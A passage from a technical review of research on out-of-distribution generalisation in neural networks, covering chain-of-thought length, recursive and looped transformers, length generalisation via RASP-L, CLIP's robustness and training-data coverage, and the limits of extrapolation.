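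Two more terms cover imperfect knowledge of the steps. Training on a finite sample adds an error that grows with √(T/n). A single predictor handles all the steps and can pool the examples, so this error grows more slowly than it would if the steps were analysed separately, when it would be proportional to T. If the steps in the new task come from a different distribution than the training steps, each step adds the largest change in loss that this shift could cause for any predictor the model could learn. Liang and colleagues also construct cases in which errors add up across steps, and others in which the √(T/n) term can't be improved.

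They tested these ideas by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to apply operations such as reversing or rotating a sequence of symbols. The table gives its accuracy on chains of different lengths.

| Training chains | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
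| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Writing out the steps greatly improves accuracy on longer chains, but the steps in a long chain are evidently harder than those in a short one. If they were equally hard and failed independently, a model with 99.3% accuracy on three steps would have about 98% on nine. The term for shifted steps allows for this extra difficulty. One likely cause is that the model has to track a longer list of remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed the running record of the current sequence and remaining operations from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

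### Too much context

A model that writes out its steps has all of them in its context, including many that don't matter for the current step. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chain-of-thought with a recursive model, which opens a fresh context for each sub-problem and passes only the answer back. Both used the same six-layer transformer design and learned from the same worked solutions. The task was to evaluate nested expressions and give the last digit of the result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) is 17, so the answer is 7.

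The training solutions were at most 595 tokens long. The table shows accuracy on new problems whose solutions were shorter or longer than this limit.

| Length relative to the limit | Chain-of-thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two models are equally accurate up to the training limit, but their accuracy differs greatly beyond it. Some of the gap comes from input length, because the chain-of-thought model must read texts longer than any it trained on, while most sub-problems stay short.

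A second set of experiments removes much of this ambiguity by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one, a number computed deep inside the expression always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. Both models were 100% accurate in distribution. In the test, the chain-of-thought model copied that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. With another shortcut, the chain-of-thought model was more accurate in distribution (99.7% against 90.3%) but far less accurate in the test (0.3% against 86.0%), so choosing between the two by in-distribution accuracy would have selected the one that generalised worse.

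The chain-of-thought model fails even though it can represent the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can recover the current sub-problem from the full text and solve it with only a constant-factor increase in parameters. But a learner biased towards short descriptions will copy a visible number if copying takes a shorter description than solving the sub-problem. They also prove that a rule learned this way must give a wrong answer to some sub-problem from its own training data when that sub-problem appears alone. The recursive model can't take such shortcuts because its input doesn't contain them. However, its guarantee covers only the sub-problems in its training data, and it too became less accurate when sub-problems grew longer.

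### Longer reasoning during training

The number of steps a model may take in training also affects which solution it learns. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, show this with a simplified one-layer transformer that must infer the coefficients of a linear relationship from examples. The network updates its estimate k times. Suppose the inputs have a variance v of 1 or 3 in training and some other value in the test. For even k and unlimited examples, the best network misses each coefficient by a fraction

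((2 − v)ᵏ − 1) / (2ᵏ − 1)

of its true value. This is zero when v is 1 or 3, so the training loss is zero for every even k. When v is 2, the error is one third of the coefficient for k = 2, one fifteenth for k = 4 and less than half a percent for k = 8. With two updates, the network can use a rule tailored to the training variances. As k grows, the solutions that fit the training data come closer to ordinary gradient descent, which works for other variances too.

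Their experiments show a similar pattern. A looped transformer had to follow a chain of four look-ups through a sequence. The training and test problems differed in whether the positions it visited had an even or odd sum. Accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops on problems like those in training, but on the other kind it kept improving up to about 44 loops.

Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve polynomial equations, rewarding only correct final answers. Performance on new equations stopped improving once the model could write 256 tokens per answer. On arithmetic with mixed operations, performance kept improving up to the largest training limit, 4,096 tokens, even when every model could write 4,096 tokens in the test. Models trained with limits of 128 or 256 tokens had learned to answer with little working. Xue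 and colleagues note that longer reasoning may not help if the model can still use a shortcut despite the extra steps and training doesn't discourage it.

### Longer inputs

A network often has to repeat a familiar operation more times when an input is longer than those it was trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict when transformers can do this. The method uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs can't contain loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

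They conjecture that a transformer that has fully learned a task is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. One transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be a short RASP-L program, and the training data must rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues give an example that breaks the last condition, where the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. If all the training strings have at most four symbols, the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits them and can be shorter than the real rule.

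Counting from one number to another has a short RASP-L program, and Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150. They knew of no such program for ordinary addition or for parity (deciding whether the number of ones is odd), and networks generalised poorly on both. Changing the format of the input and the written steps made short programs possible, and the networks then generalised much better, but a badly chosen format made an easy task harder.

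The conjecture is a form of simplicity bias in which simplicity is measured by what a transformer can compute. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved part of it using a related language, C-RASP. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealised learner will handle all lengths once its training inputs are long enough. C-RASP can't express parity, which fits the experiments.

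It is harder to determine how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) bounds this length for two-layer transformers, and the bound grows with the size of their weights. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length in general for transformers with two or more layers, though it gives an exponential bound for transformers with fixed numerical precision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds bounds that cover both the number and the length of the training examples, and calls the RASP-L conjecture and its C-RASP version the most generally predictive account so far.

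These theorems don't model how gradient descent finds a solution. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be enough, because a large network with random weights starts out mixing many computations and may not easily find the right one. Looping can help when no short program is known. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained networks to learn one RASP-L step and repeat it as often as the problem required, which improved length generalisation on parity, copying and addition. Training has to match the number of repetitions to each problem, which is difficult when nobody knows how many steps a problem needs.

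### New combinations in images

The form of a network's predictions can also affect whether it combines familiar features. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on a large red circle and three objects that each differed from it in one way: a small red circle, a large blue circle and a large red triangle. They then asked the generators to produce the four remaining combinations of size, colour and shape.

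Farid and colleagues compared two transformers that produce an image piece by piece. One predicts each piece as a choice from a fixed list, and the other predicts continuous values.

| Prediction | Familiar combinations | Two features changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Continuous values | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

The gap is 3.5 points on familiar objects and about 41 points on the small blue triangle. Other generators showed the same pattern, and adjusting the learning rate, depth, batch size and training time didn't fix the generator that chose from a list. Adding a second objective that predicts continuous internal activations helped, and it also reduced the overlap between the neurons used for different objects. More overlap between circuits is therefore not always better, since a network can combine features more freely if it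 handles colour and shape separately.

Farid and colleagues can only speculate about why continuous prediction helps. It is unclear whether the result applies to language models, which normally choose from a list of tokens. In one preliminary test, a language model had to combine two card-game rules it had learned separately. It succeeded 12.3% of the time when its intermediate steps were continuous vectors and 4.9% when it wrote them as words.

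The image descriptions also mattered. When Farid and colleagues left each feature out of the descriptions 10% of the time during training, even the continuous generators usually failed on some new combinations, although the images were the same.

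## How much depends on what the training data covers?

Many apparent successes of OOD generalisation may not be out-of-distribution. For example, sketches may be out-of-distribution for a model trained on a million photographs but not for one trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. The clearest evidence concerns CLIP models, which match images to captions, because researchers can remove chosen parts of public image collections and retrain the models on the rest.

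### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP classifies a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a re-collected version of its test set, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause of this difference. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what is usual for ImageNet networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

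They considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, captions in training, captions at test time, and the loss function. Earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues, had already ruled out the number of images.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on the captions and others on class labels for the same pictures. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below CLIP.

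They then used 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The loss function and the wording of the test captions didn't explain the robustness either.

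The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Fang and colleagues credit its diversity, but they didn't vary diversity separately, and the Flickr collection also differs from ImageNet in other ways.

### Removing similar images

Training on a web collection might help a model generalise simply because the collection contains near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP was right on 69% of the test sketches with duplicates in LAION, but on 35% of those with no similar image there.

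This correlation doesn't show how much the similar images contribute, so the researchers removed them. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that picture was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left LAION no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8% after it was retrained without near-copies of them. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

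However, removing training images that resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves many other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural photographs and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images.

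| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When its training data contains no renditions, such as drawings and paintings, CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on them. The proportion lost was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't close the gap.

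The two studies are compatible. CLIP doesn't need training on a similar sketch of a dog to recognise the one in the test, but it does much better if it has been trained on other sketches. Coverage of the style is apparently what matters, because the network can combine the style with what it has learned about dogs from photographs.

Some transfer between styles remains, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some features learned from photographs also helped with renditions.

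### When are two fragments interchangeable?

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of similarity to the training data for tasks with discrete symbols, because the usual notion is too vague to predict which new combinations a network will handle. Two fragments of an input are functionally equivalent if they have appeared in at least k of the same contexts and the outputs matched in every shared context. A learner that relies only on such evidence can replace one fragment with the other in a new context.

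Suppose the training data contains the answers in this table, and the question mark is the test.

| Person and relation | Birthplace | University | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama's spouse | Chicago | Princeton | 1964 |
| Craig Robinson's sister | Chicago | Princeton | ? |

Both descriptions refer to Michelle Obama, but a learner doesn't have to know that. The descriptions agree in two contexts, so if k is 1 or 2, the learner can treat them as interchangeable and answer 1964. If k is 3, two contexts aren't enough evidence for this.

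A low k risks false matches. Lillian Disney's spouse, Walt Disney, was born in Chicago, as was Michelle Obama. If birthplace were the only fact the training data covered for both of them, a learner with k = 1 would give them the same birth year.

The k-coverage of a training set consists of every input that one or more such replacements can turn into a training example. Anyone can compute it before training a network. Chang and colleagues call generalisation within the k-coverage pattern matching, and generalisation beyond it requires another mechanism.

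They tested the definition on two-step questions whose answers came from random tables, so that no other regularity could help. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, every test question built from familiar steps was already covered at k = 1. But a transformer trained on 10,000 examples learned questions supported by several shared contexts much sooner than those supported by one or two, so coverage with minimal evidence was evidently not enough in practice.

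Accuracy on questions outside the training data's coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance. This result is less informative than it seems, because those questions used table entries that the training data never revealed, so no learner could have beaten chance.

The definition also predicts how much data is needed. For n symbols, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner limited to k-coverage needs about

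N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

examples to answer every new question built from familiar steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. There are n³ possible questions, so the training set contains a share p = N/n³ of them. Two fragments with the same intermediate result have about n·p² observed contexts in common. When that number is small, the chance that they have at least k is roughly (n·p²)ᵏ. About n fragments lead to each intermediate result, and for chains of replacements to connect them, each must match at least about one other. So n·(n·p²)ᵏ must be about 1, and solving for N gives the formula.

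The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. In experiments with GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent ranged from 2.13 to 2.28. An exponent of 2.26 means that doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. Larger models didn't reduce this requirement.

In some tasks, one symbol both helps determine the intermediate result and enters the second step directly. Two fragments with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. As predicted, transformers stored a separate version of the intermediate result for each value of the symbol. They failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible questions. Writing out the intermediate result helped but didn't fix the problem.

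Chang and colleagues mention two ways a network can generalise beyond what its training data covers. It can use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or it can use the same operation at several steps. The looped transformers that combined reserved facts used the second way.

### Task diversity

More varied data can also change the method a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer linear relationships, each defined by eight coefficients, from up to 16 noisy examples in the input. The training data used a fixed set of M relationships, with fresh examples each time.

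Two methods are natural here. The discrete method assumes that the relationship must be one of the M in training, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The other method, ridge regression, allows any coefficients. With only one coefficient, it estimates

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the training relationships have slopes of 1 and 4, and the new one has a slope of 2. If Σx² is 16, σ² is 0.25 and the examples happen to contain no noise, ridge regression gives 1.97. The discrete method gives almost exactly 1, because that is the closest slope it considers possible.

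The discrete method has the lowest possible training loss. When trained on up to about 64 relationships, the transformers behaved like the discrete method and did badly on new relationships. When trained on more, they behaved more like ridge regression, which is optimal for new relationships. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 relationships. Training on more examples of the same relationships made the network behave more like the discrete method below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

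The discrete method also improves on new relationships as M grows, because a new relationship is more likely to be close to one of the M in the training data. We would expect this much improvement from wider coverage alone. The transformers improved much faster, so diversity must also have changed how they solved the problem. Their training loss stayed above the lowest possible value, which is hard to reconcile with the view that lower loss is nearly enough for good generalisation.

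The threshold depended on more than the data, since stronger weight decay lowered it and deeper or wider networks raised it. The shift from training to test was fairly mild, because the new relationships came from the same normal distribution as the training ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* takes its training relationships from only one region, and reports a similar transition to a general solution as that region widens.

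### Why the data can't choose the extrapolation

When test inputs lie outside the range of the training data, the training data are consistent with many continuations. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the process that generated them.

Suppose two functions differ by an average of ε (as a root mean square) over the training range, and we have n examples with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any procedure for choosing between the functions from these examples has, for at least one of them, a probability of being right of at most

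Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 10,000 examples, ε = 0.001 and σ = 1, this is 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. Training loss and validation loss within the range are both procedures of this kind. Yet outside the range, the functions may be arbitrarily far apart.

Their main example is the sine function between −π and π. Over that range it is very close to the polynomial

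x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The sine is 0 at both x = π and x = 2π, but the polynomial is about 0.007 at π and about 11.9 at 2π.

Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on the sine function and tested them between π and 3π. One received x itself and the other received sin x and cos x. These periodic features take the same values on the new inputs as on inputs in the training range. For example, x = 5π/2 is outside the training range but has the same features, (1, 0), as x = π/2, which is inside it. Both networks had an error of 0.3% on the training range. On the new range, the error was still 0.3% with periodic features but 155.9% without them.

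One of the features is the true function itself, so the network's success is unsurprising. But the choice of features had no visible effect on data like the training data. If the polynomial had been the true function, the periodic features would have produced an error of 99.8%.

These examples had no noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In principle the data distinguished the two functions, but ordinary methods still didn't do so reliably. Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, to choose among periodic, polynomial and raw features, and it selected the periodic ones in 81.3% of trials. Validating on a narrow strip just beyond the training range selected them in every trial, but this requires some data from outside the range.

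### Correct features are not enough

The same pattern appears in two scientific problems. The first was to predict a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. The training set contained 1,881 close planets, and the test set contained 481 more distant ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the mass. The second problem was to predict the rates of a simulated chemical reaction, which depend on products of concentrations.

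| Problem | Input features | Model | Error on familiar range | Error on new range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets | Raw | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Planets | Logarithms | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Planets | Logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Reaction | Raw | Network | 0.5% | 24.4% |
| Reaction | Products | Network | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Reaction | Products | Linear regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |

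The correct features helped the networks only a little. Logarithms make the relationship linear, but distant planets still have larger values than any in training, and a flexible network may not continue the straight line that far, so the model class matters as well as the features. The network was good enough for the sine function because the periodic features removed the need to extrapolate.

Aguilar and colleagues also studied periodic functions of several variables, where they knew the correct features exactly. The network still failed unless it could represent how the variables interact and had roughly 4ᵈ training examples for d variables. That is 256 examples for four variables and about 65,000 for eight.

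Partly correct features can be misleading. When the assumed frequency was 10% too low, the error was 0.004 on in-distribution data and 0.258 on out-of-distribution data. With the exact features, the error was about 0.008 on both, so choosing the frequency by in-distribution error would have favoured the wrong one. With four interacting variables, supplying the correct features for only some of them gave worse results than supplying none.

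Two further experiments used real biological data. A network trained to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.754 on slides from another hospital. (AUC is the probability that the network scores a random tumour image above a random healthy one.) Correcting each image for differences in staining raised this to 0.984. In the other experiment, networks trained on yeast DNA had to recognise protein-coding sequences in other organisms. Features based on the genetic code raised the AUC on tuberculosis bacteria from 0.459 to 0.750. They also raised it on yeast, from 0.745 to 0.962, so their benefit wasn't limited to data outside the training distribution.

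The claim that correct features are necessary is hard to test. Aguilar and colleagues accept that architecture, pretraining or data augmentation can supply them implicitly, so someone could say that any network that extrapolates well must have had them. The tumour experiment also suggests that "correct" can be interpreted somewhat loosely, since simply standardising each colour channel worked as well as the correction based on the physics of staining.

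### Does generalisation require an exact rule?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. In their view, a fitted approximation is not enough, however accurate it is on inputs like those in the training data.

A ReLU network can represent only functions made of straight pieces. If it learns x² between −3 and 3, it continues beyond 3 along a line close to 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The same network can learn the absolute value of x and extrapolate it almost perfectly, because that function consists of two straight pieces. This is good evidence that what a network can represent affects how it extrapolates.

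In another experiment, networks learned sin(x² + y²) from points in a ring and were tested on points further out. A network with sine activations had a training loss roughly 6 to 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. Its error on the outer points was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network, but both did worse than always answering 0, which would have given an error of at most 1. A search over formulas recovered the exact function, and its predictions were almost perfect.

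The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so for 56.3% of the outer test points, the training ring contained a point with the same answer. On average, these points were further from the training data than the other outer points. Distance in the input space is therefore a poor measure of coverage when the right rule makes distant inputs equivalent.

But many approximate models transfer well. The tumour network is a fitted image classifier, and correcting the stains didn't make it an exact description of cancer. The DNA classifier reached an AUC of 0.960 on the malaria parasite. Rocha and colleagues agree that GraIL, a network that predicts missing links between entities it has never seen, generalises, but they call its success graded because it still relies on a fitted score.

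The criterion's proponents acknowledge that it is not a theorem. They ask anyone who wants to refute it to produce a fitted model that agrees exactly with the true process on shifts chosen by an adversary. That is a much higher standard than good performance on new data. The criterion is close to true by definition if "generalises" means being exactly right everywhere, but the counterexamples above refute it if the word means doing well on a new hospital or organism.

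The criterion is more useful for long calculations, because small errors in an approximate step can accumulate or grow as a model repeats it, while an exact step adds none. The criterion also helps with networks that are exact in only one respect. A network designed to ignore rotation stayed accurate at new angles but failed at new distances from the centre, where it relied on a fitted function.

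### What coverage can and can't explain

Coverage explains some results better than epiplexity does. Differences in subject matter can explain why models trained on C4 did best on HellaSwag and worst on MMLU, which a single measure of structure can't do. Coverage is also the simplest explanation for why training on one domain of web text beat methods for selecting data from all of The Pile.

Training data coverage also explains some failures that circuit reuse alone would not predict. For example, the transformers had a working circuit for two-step questions but couldn't use it on the reserved facts.

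Coverage can't explain why networks trained on the same data generalise differently. The 100 BERT models differed widely on swapped subjects and objects, looped transformers succeeded where ordinary ones failed, and image generators trained on the same four objects handled new combinations very differently. In each case the architecture, the form of prediction or the random seed influenced which solution the network learned.

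It is harder to classify gains from procedural data as effects of coverage. Bracket sequences share no subject matter with English, but both involve looking up an earlier item, and that abstract pattern could count as coverage too. A network benefits from this overlap only if it uses the same computation on brackets and on words, as it does under the circuit-reuse account.
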